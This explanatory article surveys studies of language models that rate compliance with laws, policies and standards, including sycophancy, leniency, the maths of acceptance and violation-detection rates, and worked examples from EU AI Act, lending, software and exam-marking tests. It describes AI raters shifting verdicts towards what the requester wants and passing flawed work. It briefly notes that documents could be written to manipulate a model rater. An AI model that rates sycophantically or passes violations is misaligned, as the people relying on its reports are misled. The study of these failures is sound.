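# Positive bias and sycophancy in language models that rate compliance

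## What it means for a language model to rate compliance too favourably

A compliance assessment checks whether a company, a system or a person meets a law, a standard or a promise they have made. Most of the work is reading policies, technical descriptions, logs and interview notes. Companies, consultants and government agencies now give some of that reading to large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The model reads the evidence, compares it with the requirement and returns a rating. Like human assessors, models make mistakes. A model rates compliance too favourably when its mistakes lean towards a pass, so that it passes documents an expert would fail.

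### One rating from start to finish

A hypothetical lender has built software to score loan applicants. The EU's AI Act treats such software as high-risk, and its Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. The lender's engineers write two pages on how their software does this. The lender is the *audited party*, meaning the company, system or person whose compliance is in question.

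A lawyer at the lender, an outside consultant or an official at a regulator might then write a prompt for the model. It contains the text of Article 12, the two pages, and instructions to judge how likely it is that the system complies, answer on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and give reasons. The model, called the *rater* in this role, produces a few paragraphs of analysis and a number, say 4. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) used almost exactly this format to compare ten models with legal experts.

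The rating then has to affect a decision. Perhaps the lender treats 4 and above as a pass and releases the software, whereas a 2 would have led the engineers to re-examine their logs.

Prompt writers can add restraints. *Grounding* limits the rater to the documents and rules in the prompt, excluding its knowledge of the company or the law from training. In a *prior self-assessment*, the rater writes down its analysis, uncertainties or the missing evidence before it gives a rating. *Output categories* are the fixed set of ratings that the model may return, such as "compliant", "partly compliant" and "not enough evidence". To test whether any of these helps, researchers run an *ablation*, in which they remove or change one part of the prompt or system and rate the same cases again.

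To judge whether the lender's 4 is too favourable, we compare it with a *reference rating*, which comes from human experts or, where one exists, from a known right answer. If three lawyers read the same two pages and their middle score is 2, the rater's 4 is two points too high.

### Why anyone uses a model for this

Manual assessment is slow and expensive, which burdens small firms most. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that checking one AI system against the rules can take two and a half days, cost EUR 7,500 and make up as much as 17% of an AI project's total cost.

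The other pressure is the volume of assessments. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) sets out how US defence contractors must prove that they protect sensitive information. At the program's middle level, assessors check 110 security requirements and mark each one that the contractor fails as "NOT MET". A contractor with gaps can still get a conditional pass if it scores at least 80% and the gaps are of a permitted kind, and it then has 180 days to close them. A contractor that does not pass cannot get the contract. The department wrote that it could not carry out on-site assessments of roughly 220,000 contractors and subcontractors every three years; its own assessment centre had covered 357 entities so far. It therefore accredited private assessors, who are people, but an organisation with this kind of backlog might understandably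 want a language model that costs almost nothing per page.

In May 2026 the US health department, HHS, announced that it was using AI tools to analyse at least five years of audits from all 50 states, and that those leaving problems unresolved could have payments withheld, among other consequences. ChatGPT is one of the tools, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Gustav Chiarello, the official in charge, complained that under the old system each audit landed "with a thud" and nobody acted on it. Asked about mistakes by the AI, Chiarello pointed out that the reports were already public, but that does not help when the tool overlooks a problem.

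Part of the same department is building an *AI Audit Resolution Assistant* to cut the time its auditors spend reviewing and closing audits. The project's stated measure of success is the number of audits assigned to each auditor. A tool that too readily accepted a problem as resolved would do very well on that measure. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has been more tentative. In October 2026 its chief executive raised the idea of using AI to help with case reviews while leaving difficult judgements to human specialists, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*.

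### Four kinds of error

Suppose experts score five documents 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and three other raters are each off by one point on four of the documents.

| Kind of error | Scores where the experts gave 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Average size of error | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive bias | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Central tendency | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Plain error | 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 | 0.8 | 0 |

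*Signed error* is the rater's score minus the reference rating, averaged over cases. A positive signed error means the rater's scores are too favourable on average. The average size of the error, which ignores direction, is the same for all three raters, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

*Positive bias*, or *leniency*, is a systematic tendency to give ratings more favourable than the reference rating, regardless of who is asking. Random error has no consistent direction, so it makes individual ratings unreliable but roughly cancels out over many documents.

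*Central tendency* means that ratings cluster around the middle of the scale and the extremes go unused. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) found it in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, where models scored drawings of a clock, a quick test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. The models tended to give a 1 to drawings that deserved a 0 and a 4 to drawings that deserved a 5. This was barely visible in the usual summary figures. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of drawings, about as often as the best image model trained for the task.

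Central tendency can look like leniency, depending on the documents. If the middle rater in the table rates a poor company, whose documents deserve 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, it returns 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. Its signed error is then +0.8, the same as the lenient rater's. With an excellent company, it would look harsh. A positive signed error on mostly bad documents is therefore weak evidence of leniency until someone checks the errors at each level of the scale.

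*Sycophancy* is a shift in judgement towards what the user, or another party present in the prompt, seems to want. It can't be shown in the table because detecting it takes at least two prompts. The lawyers scored the lender's two pages at 2, but with a neutral prompt the rater gives them a 3. When the prompt mentions that the lender's board is hoping for a clean result before Monday's launch, it gives a 4. When a rival's lawyer asks and hints at a breach, it gives a 2. This rater has a positive bias of one point and a sycophantic shift of one point in either direction, so the rival's lawyer gets the right score only because the two errors cancel out.

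Researchers isolate the shift by comparing the same model's answers under different conditions. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares what the model tells the user directly with its verdict when the person being judged is not the one receiving the answer. That verdict is the majority over five wordings of the prompt. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses a panel of other models to score the answers, then subtracts the score under a baseline prompt from the score under each test condition. The subtraction removes any panel bias that stays about the same across conditions.

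The same subtraction removes a compliance rater's fixed leniency and leaves its sycophancy. It misses sycophancy when the rater already gives a neutral prompt a 5, the top of the scale, because the rating cannot rise any further.

Definitions of sycophancy vary. *Pander Score* (2026) measures deference on factual questions, and lists other work that looks at saving the user's face, validating emotions or endorsing the user's morals. For compliance ratings, only the judgement counts, so a rater that explains a 2 in kind words is being polite without making the rating more favourable.

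### Two ways to measure leniency

Signed error suits ratings on a scale and is easy to interpret. In the field experiment *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a model and trained human raters graded the same documents from two tasks. The model's scores averaged 13.8 and the humans' 9.6 on the first task, a signed error of +4.2. On the second, the averages were 17.3 and 11.8, a signed error of +5.5.

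However, the human raters in that experiment agreed only weakly with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, although its direction is the same on both tasks.

An average can also hide errors that cancel. *PsychAgent* (2026) compares a model's scores for AI counsellors with those of human raters. Measured against one of the raters, the model's average signed error was −0.022, which is close to zero. But the model scored two of the counsellors slightly higher than that rater did and a third clearly lower, with an error of −0.170. If the three had been suppliers bidding for a contract, the third would have been at a disadvantage that the average didn't show.

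Many compliance ratings are pass or fail, and two rates are useful for measuring them. The *acceptance rate* (the true positive rate) is the share of compliant items that the rater passes. The *violation detection rate* (the true negative rate) is the share of non-compliant items that it rejects. Both are needed because a rater can get a perfect acceptance rate by passing everything, or a perfect violation detection rate by rejecting everything. A lenient rater has a high acceptance rate and a low violation detection rate, while a strict one has the reverse. *OSReward* (2026), a test of models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, plots each judge by these two rates, with lenient judges on one side of the diagonal and strict judges on the other.

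The two measures can give conflicting results for the same rater. Raising a document's score from 1 to 2 adds as much to the signed error as raising it from 3 to 4, but if 4 and above counts as a pass, only the second change turns a fail into a pass.

### What the two rates do to a compliance report

An organisation usually wants a total: what share of the requirements does this company meet? Three quantities determine the answer that a pass-or-fail rater will give on average:

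P = g·a + (1 − g)(1 − d)

Here P is the reported compliance rate, g the true share compliant, a the acceptance rate and d the violation detection rate. The first term counts compliant items that the rater passes, and the second counts violations that it passes by mistake. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used this equation in a study of models that check feedback on students' code. Most of the models had an acceptance rate above 96% and a violation detection rate below 25%.

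A rater with a = 0.96 and d = 0.25 assesses an invented company that faces 100 requirements and truly meets 60.

- Of the 60 it meets, the rater passes 60 × 0.96 = 57.6 and wrongly flags 2.4.
- Of the 40 it violates, the rater catches 40 × 0.25 = 10 and passes 30.

For a company that meets 60% of its requirements, the rater passes 87.6% of them on average, 57.6% correctly and 30% wrongly. About a third of the passes are therefore wrong. If the pass mark were 80% of requirements, this company would clear it comfortably.

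With these two rates, the formula simplifies to P = 0.75 + 0.21g. A company that met none of its requirements would still be reported as 75% compliant, and a flawless one as 96%. A ten-point rise in true compliance would raise the reported figure by only about two points. The rater therefore overrates bad companies and makes them hard to tell from good ones. Someone who knows a and d can solve the formula for g to estimate a company's true compliance. This assumes that both rates are the same for every company, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. It would fail for a company whose violations are subtler than usual.

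Overall accuracy, the share of all items that the rater gets right, is the figure people tend to ask for first. Here is the same rater with four different companies:

| Requirements truly met, of 100 | Reported as met | Overall accuracy | Violations passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79.2 | 39.2% | 60 of 80 |
| 60 | 87.6 | 67.6% | 30 of 40 |
| 80 | 91.8 | 81.8% | 15 of 20 |
| 95 | 94.95 | 92.45% | 3.75 of 5 |

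The rater is the same in every row and always misses three quarters of the violations. Yet in the last row its accuracy is above 92%, and the reported rate is almost exactly right because 3.8 false alarms happen to offset 3.75 missed violations. A rater that passed everything would be 95% accurate in that row.

Test data often looks like that last row. Only about 7.5% of the items in Jain and colleagues' data were invalid, and they note that the high overall accuracy hid how few of these the models caught. Adding more compliant items doesn't fix this. A test of leniency needs many known violations, because with only five, catching one more or one fewer changes the measured detection rate by 20 percentage points.

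### Why a missed violation usually costs more

Financial auditors have long treated the two mistakes differently. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, covers the risk that a sample of records misleads the auditor. Under the standard, wrongly rejecting a sound balance makes the audit less efficient, because the auditor does extra work that would ordinarily lead to the correct conclusion. Wrongly accepting a misstated balance makes the audit less effective at finding misstatements. The standard doesn't concern language models, but its reasoning also applies to a model that rates compliance, because people look again at what the model flags but usually not at what it passes.

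In the worked example, a human reviewer who checks every flag reads about 12 items and clears the two or so false alarms in an afternoon. To find the 30 missed violations, the reviewer would also have to read all of the roughly 88 items the model passed, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

Wright (2026), in *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it*, reported a survey of multinational companies in which 40% of compliance teams always or often act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. Some teams probably act on AI-generated compliance ratings without review too. According to Hodge (2026), in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*, teams that skip checks on AI outputs are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine. This is a correlation, and teams that skip these checks may well be careless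 about others.

The auditors' reasoning depends on someone following up the flags. If a flag freezes a payment or ends a contract before anyone reads the file, a false alarm can do as much damage as a missed violation, and the audited party bears it.

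## Ratings of compliance with laws and policies compared with experts

Marino and colleagues compared ten models with legal experts. Five rated the documents more favourably than the experts did, and five rated them more strictly. Studies of loan files, software settings and privacy policies also found differences in both directions. The direction seems to depend on the model and on whether a document contains a flaw or merely lacks something.

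### The documents and the experts

Companies rarely publish the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires, and paying experts to write it is expensive. Marino and colleagues therefore had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 120 fictional excerpts of it in three stages. The model first described AI systems for eight high-risk uses, including credit scoring, exam proctoring and the dispatch of emergency services. It then planned how each system might breach one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and cybersecurity. Finally, it wrote the excerpts in the voice of the system's developer. A third of the excerpts were meant to lean towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

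Three legal experts, who never saw the plan, scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for its probability of compliance, and their median score, rather than the plan, became the reference rating. The full team of six consisted of two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student, all of whom listed regulation as a specialism. Their 360 individual scores covered the whole scale, including 111 scores of 5 and 56 of 1, and averaged 3.2.

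The ten models got the same articles, system descriptions and excerpts as the experts, with almost the same instructions, but only the experts could look things up. The models were also instructed to give scores that were "rigorous but fair", which was meant to discourage agreeable answers.

### Ten models, two directions

| Model | Signed error | Scored above the experts | Scored below the experts | Average size of error |
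|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 mini | +0.742 | 54.2% | 1.7% | 0.775 |
| Grok 3 mini | +0.492 | 42.5% | 4.2% | 0.592 |
| GPT-4o | +0.458 | 42.5% | 5.0% | 0.558 |
| Gemma 3 | +0.258 | 39.2% | 20.8% | 0.692 |
| Grok 4 | +0.242 | 30.8% | 10.8% | 0.475 |
| GPT-5 | −0.067 | 16.7% | 25.8% | 0.450 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.108 | 22.5% | 35.8% | 0.625 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.150 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 0.600 |
| o3 | −0.192 | 20.8% | 40.8% | 0.658 |
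| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.225 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 0.458 |

The top three models are clearly lenient. o3 mini scored 65 excerpts higher than the experts did and only two lower, and the 65 were too high by 1.4 points on average. A tendency to choose middle scores can't explain this, because the experts' average was itself close to the middle of the scale. A rater that answered 3 every time would have had a signed error of about −0.2.

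The five strict models have signed errors about the size of that −0.2 or smaller, so their errors are weaker evidence that they lean strict. The experts gave twice as many 5s as 1s, and a rater can only miss a 5 by scoring too low, so a model that avoids the ends of the scale or is just noisy will come out slightly strict on these documents. GPT-5 scored 20 excerpts too high and 31 too low, and a rater with no lean would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 too high and 36 too low, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

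Some of these models look more accurate than they are because their too-high and too-low ratings cancel out in the average. Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from the experts by an average of only −0.108, but it disagreed with them on 58% of the excerpts. o3 had a smaller average bias than GPT-4o, but its errors were larger on average when direction is ignored. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than either, and its ratings were within one point of the experts' on all but seven of the 120 excerpts.

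Marino and colleagues also converted the scores to pass or fail, counting 4 and 5 as compliant and the rest as non-compliant. They calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of compliant excerpts that a model passes with the share of its passes that are right. o3 mini had the lowest F1 score of the ten models, 0.736. It rated only two excerpts lower than the experts did, so it must have passed nearly every excerpt that they passed. The F1 score therefore implies that the experts had given a 3 or lower to roughly four in ten of the excerpts it passed.

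Newer or larger models generally leaned less towards a pass, as with GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o, o3 with o3 mini, and Grok 4 with Grok 3 mini. Models trained on legal text were still lenient. Saul, an open family of such models, had signed errors of +0.550 in its 7-billion-parameter version and +0.792 in its 54-billion-parameter version, which was the most lenient model in the study. GPT-4o became more lenient when the prompt left out the text of the Act and less lenient when it was given a harsher instruction.

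Checking one of these models against another could easily give false reassurance, because the three most lenient (GPT-4o, Grok 3 mini and o3 mini) would mostly have agreed with each other's passes. GPT-4o's agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.92 with Grok 3 mini and 0.87 with o3 mini, compared with 0.775 with the experts.

### How far the experts disagreed

The reference rating is also a matter of opinion. When the experts did their scoring, no court had interpreted the Act, and the technical standards meant to supply its details did not yet exist. The experts' agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. Marino and colleagues call this agreement moderate and too low to support strong conclusions.

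Much of the disagreement came from two experts, a strict one with an average bias of −0.917 points and a lenient one with an average bias of +0.600. The strict expert's bias was larger than any model's signed error, and the lenient expert's was larger than every model's except o3 mini's. If a company had compared the models with only the strict expert, all ten would probably have looked lenient, whereas nine would probably have looked strict compared with only the lenient expert.

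Taking the median of three scores reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If two experts give an excerpt a 3 and a 4, the third decides which of those becomes the reference rating, and a strict third expert will tend to make it the 3. The most extreme case was a credit-scoring system judged against the article on risk management, which the experts rated 1, 5 and 5. A model that answered 3 would be two points stricter than the median and two points more lenient than the dissenting expert. Leaving out the two outlying experts raises alpha to 0.786, but the researchers kept them in to avoid choosing experts after seeing the results.

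They also tested whether a model could stand in for a human annotator by comparing whose scores were closer to those of the remaining annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed against all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each passed against two, and the other seven models passed against none.

These uncertainties don't change the direction of the difference between the experts' ratings and those of o3 mini, Grok 3 mini and GPT-4o. Expert error could fully account for o3 mini's higher ratings only if the median expert were three quarters of a point too harsh. For models that differed from the experts by less than about a quarter of a point, a slightly different team of lawyers could have reversed the direction.

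### What the excerpts leave out

In a real filing, a company argues that it complies. The lender in the earlier example would surely write, repeatedly, that its logs "fully meet the requirements of Article 12". But GPT-4.1 mini was instructed to write excerpts that showed what the company did without asserting compliance, and both experts and models were instructed to ignore any self-assessment that slipped through. The test therefore leaves out one obvious source of favourable errors, a company's praise of its own work. Marino and colleagues acknowledge that developers could also write their documentation to manipulate a model that rates it.

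The instructions also required every planned breach to be a fault in the system itself, "subtle and not blatant", rather than a lie or missing detail in the documentation. Yet real assessors spend much of their time on missing information, such as a test report nobody attached or a procedure the company mentions but never describes. A model may react quite differently to such gaps than to a flaw that the text states. The studies in which raters flagged too much are mostly about such gaps.

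### Loan files with missing papers

Erste Bank in Austria has a lending policy of 90 numbered paragraphs, and staff who prepare a corporate loan must declare any of 16 predefined deviations, known as policy exceptions. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype that checks loan applications against this policy. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model newer than any in the EU AI Act test, first extracted rules from the policy. It then checked 11 real loan applications against 36 of those rules, giving one of five possible verdicts in each of the 396 checks.

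The model marked 290 checks as compliant, 41 as policy exceptions, 38 as non-compliant, 25 as lacking information and two as needing manual review. It found 11 of the 13 exceptions already known in these applications, as well as some that the earlier manual review had overlooked, such as missing collateral. Voboril concludes that the system "tends to over-flag rather than under-flag".

That conclusion is plausible, but the measurements behind it are imprecise. The study has no false alarm rate because Voboril and a bank expert examined only selected findings; classifying all of them would have taken too much work. The 290 passes are even more uncertain, because the study could not detect any violation among them that people had also missed. Detecting 11 of only 13 known exceptions is compatible with a true detection rate from about 55% to 98%.

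Some of the flags resulted from incomplete input. The model flagged a required industry risk analysis as absent from one application. Voboril counts this as correct because the input did not include the full set of documents, but a colleague with access to the rest of the file might have called it a false alarm. Most of the "missing information" verdicts also came from references to documents that the model couldn't open.

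Both misses went in the favourable direction, though two cases prove little. In the more notable one, the model recognised that an exception applied but still marked the rule as compliant, because staff had already disclosed the exception in the application. In the other, the application listed covenants (promises by the borrower, such as keeping certain financial ratios) from a previous loan, and the model couldn't tell whether they covered the new one.

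### When the right answer is "not applicable"

Missing evidence is easier to study in software. GitHub Actions builds and tests code automatically, following a configuration file called a workflow. In *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?*, Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2026) turned GitHub's own guidance into 30 criteria and applied them to 95 workflows, for a total of 2,850 checks. Four small open models answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each check, and GPT-5 decided those where the models split evenly or three ways.

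In the disputed cases that the researchers reviewed by hand, models repeatedly flagged violations where there were none. One criterion is whether a workflow validates its users' inputs. Many workflows take no inputs, but models often reported a violation anyway. They also required explicit error handling where the build tool already stops on any error. Some models faulted projects for not pinning local components to a fixed version, which is impossible on GitHub.

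The published precision and recall figures tell a more mixed story. Precision is the share of a model's "no" answers that were right, and recall is the share of the true "no" cases that the model found. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of times the model answered "no" for each time it should have. The same division works for the other answers. These are the results on 295 checks with manual labels:

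| Model | "No" answers for each true "no" | "Yes" answers for each true "yes" | "Not applicable" answers for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

All five models used "not applicable" too rarely, but they differed in what they answered instead. Gemma 3 mostly answered "no", which makes it look severe, while GPT-5 and Mistral answered "yes" too often and "no" too rarely. "Yes" usually means compliant, although it means the opposite for a few negatively worded checks. Over-flagging was common, but not universal even within this one study.

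The manual labels came from the disputed cases, so accuracy on them was poor (49% for the best model and 48% for GPT-5) and would surely be higher on an ordinary sample. The paper also reports 87% agreement between GPT-5 and expert judgement on 79 reviewed cases, which is hard to reconcile with the 48%. Its headline finding that workflows met 38% of the checks also needs care, because Abrokwah and Ghaleb counted a check as non-compliant if the models and reviewers did not settle on a verdict, which lowers the compliance rate.

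A system in live use was much better balanced. *ComplianceNLP* (2026) looks for gaps between new financial-style regulatory obligations and an institution's existing policies, and it ran for four months alongside the manual process on 9,847 regulatory updates. Its estimated recall was 96.0% and its precision 90.7%. Dividing recall by precision, as before, gives about 106 reported gaps for every 100 real ones, a slight lean towards strictness. It also found 24 confirmed gaps that the manual process had not yet flagged. Over the four months, the rate at which analysts overrode it fell from 11.4% to 6.1%. The system may have improved, or the analysts may have started to trust it more, but we can't tell which from the override rate alone.

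### Raters that passed almost everything

The most lenient model in this group of studies was Llama Guard 3, a small model that normally screens chatbot conversations for unsafe content. *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested it and four other models on cases from 20 areas, including data protection, finance and cybersecurity. The correct answers came from regulatory enforcement texts, and in most areas half of the cases complied. Llama Guard 3 answered "compliant" about 98.5% of the time and was right 51% of the time. If exactly half of all the cases complied, those figures imply that it accepted about 99.5% of the compliant cases and detected about 2.5% of the violations.

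The model may have passed nearly everything because the researchers had replaced its usual list of unsafe content with a compliance category, which was outside its normal use. For example, a company that stores customer data for too long breaks the law without writing anything a content filter would block.

The four general-purpose models in the same test were right 90% to 92% of the time. Their verdict rates suggest that each passed between 40% and 60% of the cases, which rules out a blanket bias like Llama Guard's, though a smaller bias in either direction is still possible. The cases were also easy, since accuracy stayed within four points when Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule.

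A stronger model can be just as permissive about small violations. In *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026), GPT-5 checked 299 short texts about companies for violations of a rule against outside knowledge. Simple automatic checks determined the right answers. GPT-5 passed all 220 texts that followed the rule, but it also passed 65 of the 79 that broke it, so it detected 18% of the violations.

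The breach was trivial, however. The texts said that "scientific and regulatory" event data was unavailable, when the supplied data had no regulatory category. Many human reviewers would overlook that, and some would argue that they were right to. The result shows what happens when someone relies on a model to enforce a rule to the letter, but it is much weaker evidence of whether GPT-5 would overlook a serious violation.

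### When the model is more favourable and right

Sometimes a model appears lenient because the expert made a mistake. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (Alashwali and Alhuzali, 2026) examined 100 shopping sites under Saudi Arabia's data protection law. Human analysts and GPT-5 both checked whether each privacy policy stated how long the site keeps data, the right to have it destroyed, the right to a copy, and a way to complain. The analysts and GPT-5 agreed more than 80% of the time on three of the four items.

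GPT-5 was correct in some of the disagreements. It was particularly good at finding statements that a tired reader could easily miss in policies that were very long or had misleading headings or none. When the model finds a statement that a person overlooked, it gives a more favourable rating. A study that treats human ratings as the truth will record a higher signed error and count this as positive bias, even though the model did the better job.

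The model had an easier task than the human analysts because it only had to say whether each statement was present, while they also checked the details. More than 80% of the policies that mentioned the right to destruction or a copy, or a way to complain, gave no deadline for a response. A rater could answer all the simple questions correctly and still give the impression that these policies were adequate. Alashwali and Alhuzali found that only 31% of the sites declared all four items.

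### Small differences, and differences without a direction

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, report a positive bias that is close to negligible. Their benchmark has 4,435 questions about hidden compliance risks, such as a request to use an applicant's previous salary as a measure of reliability. A rater scores each answer against a list of points it must include and a list of points it must not include. They checked the rater against a human on 36 answers written by a legal expert. The rater's signed error was +0.0264 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to about +0.1 on a 1-to-5 scale.

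Most of the benefit probably comes from the lists, which leave the rater little to decide beyond whether a given point appears. The check was also easy. Legal experts' answers in the benchmark scored 100% for avoiding prohibited content, so these 36 answers probably contained few or no violations for the rater to miss. The rater was also judging advice about compliance, and comparing advice with a reference answer is easier than comparing a company's practices with a law.

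*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) found much larger gaps between models and experts. Five models compared pairs of government and research documents on AI safety, scoring their similarity on 15 topics from 0 to 5. Three experts also scored two of the pairs, and the models' scores for those pairs differed from the experts' by between 1 and 2 points on average.

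Those differences are absolute, so they don't show whether the models rated similarity too high or too low. The experts' median scores averaged only 1.7 for one pair and 2.6 for the other, which left more room to err upwards, but that doesn't show that the models did so. Even if they did overrate similarity, that would only suggest that they overrate compliance, since two documents can be similar without either meeting a standard. Semitsu and colleagues think the gap arose partly because their prompts lacked a detailed scoring guide and worked examples. They also found that the choice of model affected the gap more than the choice of expert did, unlike in the EU AI Act test, where one expert was further out than any of the ten models.

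### What goes with favourable errors and what with strict ones

The clearest pattern is that models tended to be too lenient when a text looked complete and too strict when something was missing. The weaker models tended to pass the excerpts about the EU AI Act, which were professional and detailed but contained a subtle fault. GPT-5 did the same with paragraphs that were correct except for one wrong word. When a loan application lacked an analysis or a workflow had no input checks, models often assumed a violation, although the document might be in another folder or the requirement might not apply.

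The wording of the requirement probably affects the rating too. "Does the policy mention a right to deletion?" is easy to satisfy, and a long list of such questions can make a mediocre policy look sound. "Does the workflow handle failures explicitly?" encourages a "no" whenever the handling is implicit. A disclosure by the audited party may also make a pass more likely, though the only direct example here is the one declared exception at Erste Bank.

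Ratings also depend on the model. On the same excerpts, o3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by almost a full point, and on the same workflows, Gemma 3 reported far too many violations while Mistral reported too few. An organisation therefore can't tell from the type of document alone whether its model will be too lenient or too strict.

The pattern about absence also has a serious weakness because it comes from comparing studies of loan applications, workflows and AI Act excerpts, which differ in almost everything, including the models, the scales and the people who supplied the right answers. A better test would take one excerpt with a known fault and make a second version that omits the faulty passage. If the same model caught the fault but missed the omission, the explanation would look much stronger.

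## Leniency when models mark exams, check feedback and judge completed tasks

Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a document complies with the AI Act, so when a model rates it more favourably than they do, the lawyers may be wrong. That explanation is much less plausible when a model approves a comment about a line of code that doesn't exist. Researchers have tested models on several tasks that have firmer right answers like this but still involve checking work against a standard, as an auditor does. Most models passed too much bad work, and they were lenient more consistently than with compliance documents. A few were strict, and in one recent study models caught most of the violations.

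### Comments on students' code

Jain and colleagues started with 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen models each corrected the programs and wrote comments explaining the mistakes. The same models then rated all the comments as valid or invalid. They could see the assignment, the student's program, the corrected program and the test results, and the prompt included a warning that some comments might be invalid.

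Human experts labelled the 5,973 comments that six of the models had written and found 453 of them, or about 7.5%, invalid. Most of the invalid comments gave incorrect advice, and a fifth referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. Some comments are hard to judge because they are half right. For example, a comment might correctly point out that a program fails to swap two numbers, then suggest a change that doesn't swap them either.

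Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid comments and rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all fourteen models, so a second opinion from another of these models would not have caught them.

Applying these rates to the 5,973 labelled comments shows how the rarity of invalid comments hid the problem:

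| Rater | Valid comments passed, of 5,520 | Invalid comments rejected, of 453 | Overall accuracy | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 5,520 | 0 | 92.4% | no rejections |
| Passes 96% of valid, rejects 25% of invalid | 5,299 | 113 | 90.6% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4,626 | 242 | 81.5% | 21% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments of any model, yet it has the worst overall accuracy in the table.

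The rater in the middle row misses three quarters of the invalid comments, yet two thirds of its rejections are false alarms (last column) because there are so many valid comments. A compliance team that sees mostly false alarms therefore can't conclude that its rater is strict.

The raters could also be too harsh. The experts judged 92.8% of one model's comments valid, while the raters' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, so the largest error was an underestimate of 17.6 points. Jain and colleagues expect other fields to have the same problem with invalid items, but they tested only feedback on code.

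### A legal exam that no model passed

Poland's National Appeal Chamber settles disputes over public contracts. Candidates for the chamber must write a judgment on a case they haven't seen before. To pass, they must score at least 50 points out of 100 and make no fundamental errors. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models take this exam. The official committee marked the scripts, and then GPT-4o marked them too, given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

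| Script written by | Total, of 100: committee / GPT-4o | Substance, of 90 | Use of legal provisions (part of substance), of 30 | Language, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 / 88 | 30 / 80 | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 / 90 | 23 / 82 | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 / 85 | 5 / 77 | 0 / 28 | 3 / 8 |

The committee failed all three scripts, but GPT-4o would have passed all three comfortably. Its signed error was about +63 points. It also barely distinguished between the scripts, scoring GPT-4.1 three points above Bielik when the committee had them 29 points apart in the same order.

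GPT-4o's marks for language were within a point of the committee's for the two larger models. For the use of legal provisions, however, the committee gave all three scripts zero, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28 out of 30. Claude's script cited articles that do not exist, GPT-4.1 discussed a legal problem that wasn't in the case, and Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding.

Karp and colleagues describe "deceptive plausibility". GPT-4.1's script in particular looked like the work of a professional, and the judgments initially seemed legally sound even to the committee, which changed its mind on closer reading.

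The test was small, with three scripts on one case and a single rater, GPT-4o, which was already old in 2025. All the scripts were bad, so we can't tell from the results whether GPT-4o would have given a good script a higher mark or whether it gives nearly everything between 85 and 90. The committee's published feedback is also inconsistent. The committee faulted Claude for choosing a panel of one judge instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for choosing several judges when the case needed one. But that inconsistency can't account for a gap of 51 points or more on every script.

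GPT-4o did much better on narrow questions about the same kind of case. In a separate test on 101 cases, Karp and colleagues asked it to extract facts such as whether the appellant had sent the other side a copy of the appeal. It averaged 97.7% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions. Some of these were easy because nearly every case had the same answer, but the contrast with the exam is still large. A model can apparently extract such facts accurately and still be very bad at judging legal arguments.

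### Agents that stop before the task is done

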